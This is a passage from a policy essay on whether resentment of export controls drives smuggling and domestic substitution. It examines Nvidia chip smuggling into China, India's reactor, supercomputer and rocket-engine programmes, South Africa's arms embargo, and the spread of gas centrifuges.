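The Justice Department's account of the Super Micro case contains nothing about loyalty to China or contempt for the export controls. The messages it describes are about how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme. This is weak evidence that the defendants had no such feelings. Prosecutors had to show that the defendants knew they were breaking the law, not that they resented it, and would choose messages accordingly. There is good evidence that smugglers were paid but almost none about what they thought of the controls, though a fuller record may emerge at Liaw's trial.

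Final buyers, such as university or military laboratories, pay the markup on smuggled chips, so they have motives other than profiting from it. Some may well resent the controls, but they were looking for Nvidia chips before the controls existed. Patriotism, if it affects them at all, might even reduce smuggling. Beijing has been urging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so a patriotic buyer has a reason to choose Huawei over a smuggled American server at twice the normal price.

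The best-documented criticism of the rule comes from Nvidia, whose chief executive, Huang, has argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only makes them stronger. Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers, but officials have asked whether it looked hard enough at its customers. Bloomberg identified the intermediary in the Super Micro case as OBON, a Bangkok company. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials told Bloomberg the intermediary plainly lacked the data-centre space for the servers it was buying. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a "red flag".

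Nvidia thought the rule foolish, and it also made money on each sale. GZERO Media reports that the checks often fell to local salespeople, who had good reason to approve customers. Nvidia may have checked less carefully because of its opinion or its commercial interest, and its earlier conduct can't show which mattered more.

### Selling the chips is legal in China

A vendor in Shenzhen who sells a restricted Nvidia server breaks no Chinese law, as Epoch and GZERO Media note. The trade is therefore quite open. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Ferreira (2026) writes in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that finding one of these servers in Shenzhen is a matter of asking the right person.

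This makes the vendor's opinion of American policy nearly irrelevant. In the trader's decision rule, the weight given to conscience is already about zero for a vendor who regards an American regulation as another country's business, as a British bookseller might regard a foreign book ban. The vendor need not think the rule unjust, and a further loss of legitimacy can hardly lower that weight.

A fairer rule might not change this either, unless it also became Chinese law. A Security Council resolution could bring that about by obliging China to restrict its own traders, but China could veto it.

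The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that many Chinese technology firms avoid having Nvidia hardware on their own books, apparently because they fear it might expose them to American sanctions. That fear depends on how much business a company does abroad, and a small vendor with no foreign business has little to lose.

People elsewhere in the supply chain, such as an American salesman or a Taiwanese broker, may by contrast be breaking the law of the country where they live, and usually have to lie to an employer or an official as well. If a belief that the controls are illegitimate makes smuggling easier, it should do so mainly among these people. Their opinions of the controls are also the least known.

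### Smuggling from 2022 to 2025

The first controls, in October 2022, were already unilateral and openly aimed at China. But the policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. Between those dates, Washington had banned the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to fit the first limits, so Chinese companies could no longer legally buy an adequate substitute. Prosecutors also date the start of the Super Micro scheme to around October 2023.

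Scarcity explains this delay better than resentment does, because resentment should have appeared in 2022. The comparison is imperfect, since demand for AI chips was soaring after the release of ChatGPT and smugglers needed time to find customers. The 2023 rule was also broader, which gave more people a reason to resent it.

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, which had imported almost $18 billion worth. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China during the same period. Some traders seem to have stocked up before the ban. One Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March, which Tom's Hardware interpreted as preparation for the April controls.

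After Washington eased its restrictions on H20 sales in July, black-market demand seemed to fall, according to Epoch. The controls had hardly gained legitimacy, and the revenue share agreed in August gave critics another objection. If contempt for the rule were the main cause of smuggling, smuggling might have been expected to grow, but nobody has reported that it did. This evidence is incomplete because Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch could not tell whether the black market recovered.

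Epoch estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, while the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. Much of the growth therefore came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips, so it is weak evidence that more people had become willing to smuggle.

### Prices and Nvidia's cull of customers in 2026

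The price of a server with eight B300 chips, a Blackwell model, shows how the market changed after the Super Micro arrests.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Chinese price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Roughly $570,000 to $680,000, implied by the multiple | 5 to 6 |

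The figures for 2025 and April come from The Standard, whose industry sources said prices rose sharply after the March prosecution put pressure on the black market. The November figure, from Ferreira, is the top of the range, not a typical price. Older hardware also became more expensive, and by June servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

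Prices for smuggled chips rose. If many more people had become willing to break the rule, supply would have increased and prices would have fallen, other things being equal. The rise suggests that smuggling had become harder or that demand had outgrown supply, and probably both. Usage of several leading Chinese AI models grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and early spring.

In July the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. Nvidia's staff had begun to visit data centres, verify contracts and interview the chips' intended users. Many of the companies that failed the review were small cloud providers. They could reapply, and failing did not prove that they had diverted chips.

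The cull is a useful test because Nvidia's opinion of the controls did not change. Huang went on lobbying for looser rules until the scandal in November. There is also no sign that Asian cloud companies or Chinese traders had come to see the controls as fairer. But the pressure from Washington changed, and access to the chips changed with it. Soha, a Vietnamese news site relaying the *Financial Times*, described a severe shortage in China that summer. One Chinese technology executive said that every domestic supplier had sold out, even of low-end chips that nobody had wanted before.

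Traders could not easily find a substitute for Nvidia, as they could for a broker. This suggests that smuggling did not depend mainly on how many people were willing to do it. The perceived legitimacy of the controls may still affect how quickly new routes open, but willingness to smuggle did not prevent a shortage in the first few months.

It is unclear how much of that shortage Nvidia caused. The report of the cull rests on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. The Super Micro arrests had already frightened traders, and in May the Commerce Department issued guidance aimed at the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Beijing was also withholding approval for purchases of the H200, which Washington had agreed to allow. These other causes could reduce supply without changing anyone's view of whether the controls were fair.

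The Megaspeed affair may yet change how people view the controls. Officials took two years to blacklist a company they suspected and acted only after a scandal, which has given people who already doubted the controls a reason to think that Washington enforces them selectively. But the remote-access rule and Nvidia's instruction to its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia also came in November. Because enforcement, scarcity and the reputation of the controls all changed in the same month, it will be very hard to tell which of them caused any later rise or fall in smuggling.

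## Building substitutes after denial: India, South Africa and the gas centrifuge

Smugglers can supply a target state for a while, but the state depends on foreign suppliers until its own industry can make the goods. Goswami concludes that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by strengthening their own capabilities. Some countries have done so, but it is harder to establish whether a sense of injustice drove them or they simply had nowhere left to buy the goods.

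A grievance over denied technology can help a government sustain work on a domestic substitute. Taxpayers may accept an expensive domestic product if they think foreigners have insulted the country. Finance ministers may hesitate to cut a project that has become a national cause, and engineers who could earn more abroad may stay to work on it. When the first prototype fails, officials can blame the foreigners who withheld the parts, which gives them time to build a second.

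Such support matters most for slow projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 10 per cent chance each year of cancelling a project, and that public anger at foreign denial halves that chance. The anger would raise a three-year project's chance of survival from 73 to 86 per cent, and a twenty-year project's from 12 to 36 per cent.

Even without resentment, a project is harder to cancel when the country cannot import the technology instead, and engineers may stay because the programme offers good jobs.

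### When outside pressure strengthens a government

The best-known evidence that foreign pressure can backfire concerns whether regimes survive it. In *Claims to legitimacy count*, Grauvogel and von Soest (2014) compared 120 episodes between 1990 and 2011 in which the United States, the European Union or the United Nations imposed sanctions on authoritarian governments. They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that regularly accompanied a regime's survival or fall. The method scores each episode from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition, such as "comprehensive sanctions".

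They found that sanctions strengthened a regime when it managed to make them part of its case for ruling. According to the working-paper version, *Claims to Legitimacy Matter* (2013), this happened most often when the sanctions hit the whole population and the regime had both strong claims to legitimacy at home and few links with the sanctioning country.

*Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes*, the two researchers' summary for the website Democratic Audit, explains how a government benefits from sanctions. First, its elite becomes more united. In Zimbabwe, ministers and party officials asked European representatives to keep them on the sanctions list because they feared that colleagues would call them sell-outs if they were removed. Second, the government can treat criticism as disloyalty, as Uzbekistan's did when it accused the main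 opposition party of sacrificing the national interest for Western support. Third, ordinary people may come to believe the official story, especially where the state controls the media.

Grauvogel and von Soest asked experts to describe how each government under sanctions claimed legitimacy. They did not measure what citizens believed about their rulers or whether anyone thought the sanctions were fair. A government with a strong ideology might also survive for other reasons, such as a disciplined ruling party.

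Their findings apply only loosely to technology. Cuba and Eritrea have outlasted long periods of sanctions without becoming known for advanced industry. Export controls on particular goods don't affect a whole population as a trade embargo does, and China has far more links with the United States than North Korea has. India was a democracy, so the study doesn't cover it. At most, the findings suggest that a government which survives pressure can keep paying for a long programme and may find foreign pressure useful as an excuse. *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure* (von Soest, 2023) notes that authoritarian rulers often blame sanctions for their economic troubles. India's nuclear officials had a similar explanation for missing their targets.

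### Indian reactors after 1974

India wanted its own nuclear industry long before other countries refused to supply it. The physicist Homi Bhabha founded a research institute in 1945, two years before independence, and the government created an Atomic Energy Commission in 1948. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, traces the ambition to a nationalist belief that Western technological superiority had made colonial rule possible. Prime ministers kept the programme under their personal authority. In 1958 the government adopted Bhabha's plan to start with Canadian-designed reactors fuelled by India's scarce uranium and eventually switch to its plentiful thorium. Self-reliance was therefore policy before technology denial began, and it grew out of a resentment of colonialism that reforming export controls could not have removed.

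India also had a lot of foreign help. Tellis points out that outsiders contributed to its first two research reactors, to the plant that later separated plutonium for its weapons, and to the reactor design its power stations still mainly use.

Most of that help stopped after India's nuclear test in May 1974. Canada had built the first reactor at the Rajasthan power station and was helping with the second when it pulled out, leaving India to build most of the second unit itself, according to Frontline's *Thwarted nuclear ambitions* (2000). The first unit took about eight years from the start of construction to commercial operation, and the second took 13, finishing in 1981. The first reactor at Madras, which India built without a foreign partner, also took 13 years. Losing Canadian help may have delayed each reactor by about five years, although that figure includes any delays with other causes.

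Indian officials described the regime as unjust. They had called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory since refusing to sign it in 1968. In 1998, after India's second series of nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, attacked what he called "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*.

Nuclear officials have usually blamed foreign sanctions for the programme's slow growth, and Tellis thinks there is much truth in this. But sanctions cannot explain the first big failure, which was missing the target Bhabha set in 1954 of 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. When denial began in 1974, India had only about 1,330 megawatts in operation or under construction. Since a reactor took at least eight years to build, the target was already out of reach.

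After the Madras reactor started up in 1984, the Department of Atomic Energy planned to reach 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. India had 2,280 megawatts when that year began, largely because the programme lacked money. Frontline reports that the plan needed about 150 billion rupees by 1997–98 and that the government provided 26 billion. The state nuclear company borrowed much of the rest at interest rates of 12 to 17 per cent. It had also bought equipment for ten reactors before starting civil works on any of them, and more than 10 billion rupees' worth lay unused. Safety reviews after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl caused further delay.

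According to Tellis, successive governments paid generously to keep the nuclear establishment running but were reluctant to pay for large numbers of reactors because the electricity was expensive. National grievance, which might have been expected to protect nuclear spending, may have kept the laboratories open without persuading anyone to buy much of what they designed.

Denial doesn't account for all the programme's technical problems either. The worst performer in Frontline's account is the Canadian-built reactor, whose permitted output fell from 220 to 100 megawatts after a shield cracked. The rated capacity of the Indian-built reactors fell by only about 6 per cent, from 235 megawatts to 220. India went on to design 540-megawatt and then 700-megawatt reactors, and to build its own heavy-water and uranium-enrichment plants.

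The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not allow general nuclear sales to India until 2008, according to The India Forum (2019). India's choices after access returned may show whether it resented the denial. India kept building its own reactors and planned ten 700-megawatt units. But it also expanded an existing Russian project and negotiated for French and American reactors, which suggests that it was willing to import. Problems with financing and accident liability slowed the French talks and stalled the American plans. By 2024 India had about 7,400 megawatts of nuclear capacity, still less than Bhabha had promised for 1980.

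### The Cray and the PARAM

India's supercomputer programme produced a result much more quickly. In the 1980s the Indian government wanted an American Cray to forecast the monsoon. The US government worried that Indian scientists might also use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. In 1987 it approved a single-processor Cray X-MP/14 instead of the two-processor model India had requested. It refused to approve another Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The popular account that America denied India a supercomputer is therefore only partly right.

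In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune, with three years and roughly 300 million rupees (about $20 million) to build its own supercomputer. The engineers connected many cheap processors so that each could work on part of a problem at the same time, rather than copy the Cray, which used a small number of very fast, specially made processors. Their machine, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991. With 256 processors it had a theoretical peak of about one billion calculations a second, several times that of the Cray X-MP/14, though the PARAM ran real programs at perhaps a tenth to a fifth of its peak.

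Engineers at the National Aeronautical Laboratory in Bangalore had already built a small parallel computer, Flosolver, in 1986. The PARAM programme is still the clearest of India's three cases of denial speeding up substitution, because India went from having no large supercomputer project in 1987 to having a working machine by 1991.

It is less clear that resentment contributed much to the project. The Indian government needed computing power and could not rely on American licences to get it, which was reason enough to spend $20 million. The project was also too short for public anger to much affect its survival. Indian engineers and politicians have long told the story as one of wounded pride, and pride may have helped to recruit a good team.

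Moreover, PARAM's processors were imported. The first model used transputers, chips designed for parallel computing by the British company Inmos and sold on the open market. Later models used processors from the American companies Intel and Sun Microsystems. India had built a substitute for the finished computer but still bought its most difficult component abroad, which is a large part of why it could finish so quickly. Foreign supercomputers were also getting faster. In 1991, the year of PARAM 8000, Cray introduced the C90, whose peak speed was about 16 times that of the Indian machine.

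### The cryogenic rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both of which must stay extremely cold. It is one of the hardest engines to build, but it gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, so it is useful for the top stage of a rocket carrying communications satellites to high orbits.

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) had relied on foreign technology as well as its own work. In *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*, Prasad, Jishnu and Kumar describe a history of imports and collaboration with Western and Soviet-bloc countries. French engineers, for instance, had shared the technology behind India's large liquid-fuelled engine.

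In January 1991 ISRO agreed to buy two cryogenic stages from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more. The contract was worth 2.35 billion rupees, or about $120 million, according to an opinion article in The Week. Two months earlier, the United States had changed its law to require sanctions for transfers of this kind. It imposed them on both organisations in May 1992, banning trade with them for two years. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, access to the commercial launch market and a part in the International Space Station if it withdrew. In July 1993 Russia told India it could no longer transfer the technology.

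Many Indians thought the stated reason for the sanctions was a pretext. No country had fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, because cryogenic fuel is impractical for a weapon that must be ready to launch at short notice. American and French companies had also offered India cryogenic engines at higher prices, so ISRO's leaders suspected Washington of protecting the American launch industry. However, the Missile Technology Control Regime did cover the deal. Its rules listed any rocket engine above a certain total impulse (thrust added up over the whole burn), and The Week puts the Russian stage at about 50 times that limit. One ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, had warned before the sanctions that they were inevitable and that a weakened Soviet Union would give way, but by his own account nobody would listen.

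ISRO renegotiated the contract to buy complete stages without the technology, and in 1994 it started a project to build its own. Late that year, police in Kerala arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led its cryogenic work, on charges of selling rocket secrets. Federal investigators later found the charges false, but the affair disrupted the project at its start. The first rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine failed in April 2010. The second put a satellite of nearly two tonnes into orbit on 5 January 2014, more than twenty years after the Russian withdrawal.

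India had Russian cryogenic stages for part of that time. It used them on six flights between 2001 and 2010, two of which failed. The stages gave ISRO time to develop its own engine, but may have made that work less urgent.

Public resentment is a more plausible influence here than in the supercomputer programme, because the project had to survive two decades, a criminal investigation and a failed launch. ISRO also had a practical reason to persist, since its stock of Russian stages was limited and it had seen how easily Washington could interrupt the supply. The dates do not show whether the project continued because of anger at the sanctions or prudence about future ones.

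For smaller components, substitution can depend heavily on ordinary commercial conditions. In the 1980s ISRO had trouble buying an American ingredient for solid rocket fuel. It switched to a domestic one that delivered more energy and aged better, and a company in Mumbai manufactured it. ISRO's chemists also learned to make a material similar to Kevlar, the strong synthetic fibre, but Indian firms would not produce it because ISRO needed so little. ISRO bought an equivalent from Europe instead, although it had the same complaint against the United States in both cases.

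### South Africa under an embargo most states accepted

On 4 November 1977 the UN Security Council unanimously banned arms sales to South Africa. Britain, France and the United States could each have vetoed the ban but voted for it. Black activist Steve Biko had died in police custody in September, and in October the government had outlawed many of the organisations opposing apartheid, its system of white minority rule. Von Soest counts only two countries that the Council sanctioned before 1990, Rhodesia and South Africa.

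Under this embargo, South Africa smuggled weapons on a large scale and built an arms industry that exported its own weapons. If perceived injustice drives evasion and domestic substitution, the embargo should have produced unusually little of either.

South Africa's best-known success combined evasion with domestic substitution. Space Research Corporation, a company on the US-Canadian border led by the artillery designer Gerald Bull, secretly supplied South Africa with tens of thousands of long-range shells, along with gun barrels and designs. Bull pleaded guilty in 1980 to breaking American export law and went to prison. By then South African engineers were using the technology to develop the G5, a howitzer with a longer range than most Western guns of the time. It entered service in about 1983, and South Africa later sold it to Iraq.

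South Africa already had an arms industry before the compulsory embargo of 1977. The Security Council had called for a voluntary embargo in 1963, and South Africa founded an aircraft manufacturer soon afterwards and the state arms company Armscor in 1968. The industry had time to learn from making foreign weapons under licence, such as an Italian jet trainer, before the 1977 embargo cut off most suppliers.

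International agreement on the embargo had some effect on enforcement. France had been South Africa's main supplier of combat aircraft. After the vote, it stopped the delivery of two submarines and two corvettes its shipyards were building for the country, at a cost to its own industry. Israel publicly accepted the embargo but secretly continued to cooperate with South Africa, including on upgrades to its ageing French fighters. In March 1987, the Israeli government announced it would sign no new military contracts with South Africa. A recent American law required a report, due two weeks later, on countries breaking the embargo, and those countries could lose American military aid. The threat to aid seems to have influenced Israel more than ten years of international disapproval.

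The embargo also weakened South Africa's military. The country could make good guns and armoured vehicles, but it never produced a modern fighter of its own, and in 1991 it cancelled its project to design one. By 1987 its air force was facing newer Soviet-made aircraft over Angola and could no longer count on controlling the air. In 1984 the Security Council asked countries not to buy South African arms, which made it harder for the industry to spread its costs over export sales.

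The embargo's perceived legitimacy among other countries therefore did not prevent substitution, because the white government decided whether to build substitutes, and it rejected the embargo as part of a "total onslaught" against the country. Many Black South Africans supported sanctions, and the African National Congress, the leading movement against apartheid, campaigned for them. Their approval had little effect on the arms programme because they had no vote on the budget and were largely excluded from the programme's senior engineering jobs. Indigenization depends on the judgement of the people who control the money and the skilled labour, though wider opinion can affect whether foreign suppliers and customers cooperate.

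This doesn't show that a sense of injustice drove the white government either. South Africa was fighting in Namibia and Angola and expected to keep fighting. A government at war that cannot import weapons will try to make them even if it privately considers the embargo fair.

### The same grievance, different results

India and South Africa differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of resentment. Comparing projects within each country is more useful because the government, the public and the complaint stay roughly the same while the technology changes.

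| Project | Start of denial | First domestic success | Approximate time | What the country still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian power reactors | 1974 | Madras, 1984 | 10 years | Most of the capacity planned for 2000 |
| Indian supercomputer | 1987 | PARAM 8000, 1991 | 4 years | Its own processor chips |
| Indian cryogenic engine | 1993 | Successful flight, 2014 | 20 years | A larger engine, until 2017 |
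| South African howitzer | 1977 | G5, about 1983 | 6 years | Little, for this class of weapon |
| South African fighter | 1977 | None | Cancelled after 14 years | A modern combat aircraft |

The start date for denial in each row is a simplification, since some restrictions came earlier and some work was already under way. Even so, the gaps between projects are too large to put down to differences in resentment. India took about five times as long to replace the Russian engine as the Cray, and South Africa had more success replacing artillery than aircraft. The quick projects could draw on parts or designs from abroad, and the slow ones required long testing of materials and machinery that few people knew how to make.

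Resentment could still have shortened every project by a similar amount, which this kind of comparison would not show. Detecting that effect would require knowing how fast India could have built the same engine without feeling wronged.

### Gas centrifuges and the limits of denial

There are more cases involving the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the lighter ones, which sustain a nuclear chain reaction, slightly more concentrated near the centre. A plant passes the gas through a long series of these machines, called a cascade. The same technology can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so supplier states have tried hard to control it.

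Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled parts. He studied the history of 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. In his account, the once-real technological barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a slightly different count, saying that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help.

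American experts had expected something similar. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, Union Carbide, which ran enrichment plants for the US government, estimated in 1964 that one class of countries would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five if they had some technical knowledge of American work. By that estimate, keeping that knowledge secret would delay them by about three years.

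Kemp sees some value in controls because they force a country to develop its own machines and spend time correcting faults, and they restrict access to high-performance centrifuges. However, he studied countries that had centrifuge programmes, so his evidence cannot show how many others never started one because controls made the prospect look too expensive.

Grievance doesn't easily explain every country's success with centrifuges. Italy and Sweden developed them, though neither was a target of Western denial as India was, and neither went on to build a bomb. Capable engineers and an interest in nuclear power were enough. Kemp recommends that governments pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, particularly threats to their security and the pursuit of status. A state that feels humiliated by an unequal regime might seek status as a result, but Kemp's cases don't separate that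 motive from fear of a neighbour.

### Why many bomb programmes stalled

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that nuclear weapons projects became slower and failed more often even as the technology became easier. The seven countries that began dedicated projects before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after an average of about 17 years. Six had failed, and Iran's project was unresolved.

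Hymans gives export controls some of the credit, but notes that they became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. He mainly blames bad management. Scientists do good work when managers respect their professional judgement, and the later projects were mostly in countries whose rulers relied on bribery and threats. National wealth mattered less. China got the bomb while suffering from famine, whereas oil-rich Libya bought centrifuge equipment from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan and left much of it in the packing crates.

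Iraq provides the strongest evidence in any of these cases that anger at foreigners improved technical work. In 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, a reactor that Iraq was building. Hymans writes that the attack awakened the national pride of Iraq's nuclear scientists. Saddam Hussein released the best of them, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest to lead a serious weapons project, which went well for a few years although the country's skills had hardly changed. But Jafar's release and the new political commitment came at the same time as the anger, so the anger itself may have achieved little. Bombing a reactor is also a much greater provocation than refusing an export licence.

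In the mid-1980s Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. He made scientists compete against one another and set impossible deadlines. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid. Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium.

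Hymans observes that the harder leaders pushed for a bomb, the less productive their programmes became. A grievance can therefore slow a programme if it makes politicians impatient. But he also thinks nationalist fervour can partly make up for poor organisation, and he advises outside powers to avoid attacks that unite scientists with rulers they otherwise dislike. He considers economic sanctions safer in this respect and sabotage a borderline case.

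This argument rests on few cases, and the average of 17 years comes from only three projects. Early and late projects also differed in more than management, since several early ones belonged to great powers with large scientific establishments. Hymans's detailed evidence comes from four case studies, according to a review of his book for the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Other research supports him on two of the failures, Iraq and Libya. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that both dictators weakened their state institutions to protect their own power and then lacked the means to manage a complex programme. Kemp likewise names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own politics and bureaucracy, and adds that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

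Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a working centrifuge is only one step towards a bomb. Both consider the ability to run a research programme more important than access to foreign equipment. Their evidence suggests that a supplier state trying to predict how soon denial will produce a substitute would learn more by studying the target's engineers and managers than its speeches about injustice.

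It also matters whether the denied technology is still advancing. Kemp attributes the spread of centrifuges partly to the growth of countries' skills while nuclear weapons technology has hardly changed. A government that wants a bomb can stop improving its centrifuges once they can enrich enough uranium. India's computer engineers had to keep improving PARAM, because its customers could always compare it with the latest Cray.

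## China's replacement of American AI chips

Chinese AI chip designers are trying to catch up with Nvidia in much the same way. China is also the closest thing to a test of whether resentment leads a target state to build substitutes. In 2025 the US government twice agreed to resume sales, first of Nvidia's H20 and then of the more powerful H200. The Chinese government turned away most of the chips, even though Chinese substitutes were still scarce and inferior.

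### Chinese policy before the controls

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before the current American restrictions began in 2018. A science plan published in 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2014 the government set up a national chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion). An industrial strategy called Made in China 2025 followed in 2015. Gregory Allen quotes its targets in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Chinese companies were to supply 30 per cent of the equipment for fairly advanced chips and make immersion lithography machines by 2025, and to make extreme-ultraviolet machines by 2030.

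Allen notes that the United States had tried for decades to keep the most advanced chipmaking tools for its allies and sell China older ones. Chinese planners in 2006 therefore already had some experience of technology denial. Their early plans show only that China wanted a domestic industry before the stricter controls arrived.

In 2015 the American government refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it suspected a link to nuclear weapons research. Tianhe-2's engineers used an accelerator of their own instead, and the upgraded machine entered the world rankings in 2018. This is better evidence that denial led to substitution than the case of Sunway TaihuLight, another Chinese supercomputer, which took first place in 2016 with Chinese-designed processors and nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed.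 A different institute built the Sunway, and an earlier model with Chinese processors had been running since 2011.

### Spending, mandates and buyers after 2018

In April 2018 Washington stopped American companies from selling components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and within weeks ZTE suspended most of its business. According to Allen, Chinese leaders treated the episode as a turning point and used it to justify a more aggressive pursuit of self-reliance. Companies reacted too, and in 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, which occupied more than 800 people full time at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so fear of future controls explains the campaign better than resentment of existing ones.

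Huawei, the telecoms company that also designs China's leading AI chips, had less time to prepare. Washington blacklisted it in May 2019. That same year, Huawei launched its first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, manufactured by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2020 Washington stopped TSMC from manufacturing Huawei's designs. China therefore had a capable AI chip of its own before the controls on AI chips began, but Huawei could no longer have it made at TSMC and turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

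Public spending rose after these shocks. The Big Fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and another 344 billion in 2024. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, estimates total public funding since 2014 at $150 billion. The change in research spending is less clear. Allen collected figures from eight Chinese chip equipment makers and found that it grew very fast both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021.

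Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips generally worked better. Shivakumar and colleagues argue that the controls gave these companies their own reason to switch, since they could now lose their foreign suppliers. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment held only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, although much of the gain was probably in equipment for older kinds of chips.

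Some of the new demand came from government orders. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips. A further plan, to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, reserves at least 80 per cent of the technology for local suppliers, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026).

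The need for these orders suggests that commercial buyers were not angry enough to switch unprompted. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey, Chinese technology executives said their companies were spending 30 per cent of their budgets for AI accelerators (chips specialised for training or running AI models) on Chinese products and expected to spend 46 per cent over the next year. Executives who wanted to punish the United States could have moved faster, though they might have had trouble finding enough Chinese chips.

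### Chinese opinion of American restrictions

Public anger could still help a government to keep paying for substitutes. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, tested whether American trade barriers make Chinese citizens less willing to trade. They ran three online experiments, each with about 3,000 people, who were younger and better educated than the general population. Some randomly chosen participants first read that the United States had raised its trade barriers. Everyone then chose what China should do with its own barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot).

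| Survey | Average score without the reminder | Effect of the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | About −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | About 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

The first two surveys also included separate experiments on technology. Participants who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. Steinberg and Tan say this result closely mirrors the one on trade.

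In the second survey, some participants read that the United States had raised barriers against all its major trading partners, while others read that it had raised them most against China and cancelled increases for other countries. The second group's average score was only 0.14 of a point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unequal treatment therefore added little to the reaction against the barriers themselves in this experiment, although critics of the chip controls complain loudly that they single out China.

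Most of the reaction was a broader turn against open trade rather than a wish to retaliate. In the 2021 survey, attitudes to trade with the United States accounted for only about 9 per cent of the effect. Steinberg and Tan suggest several possible reasons for the reaction, including resentment, a belief that other countries no longer respect free trade, and a new awareness of how vulnerable trade makes China, but they did not test which was at work. Someone can feel vulnerable without thinking the barriers unfair, so the experiments don't isolate resentment. Participants also gave their opinions just after a reminder, and none had to give up a better foreign product.

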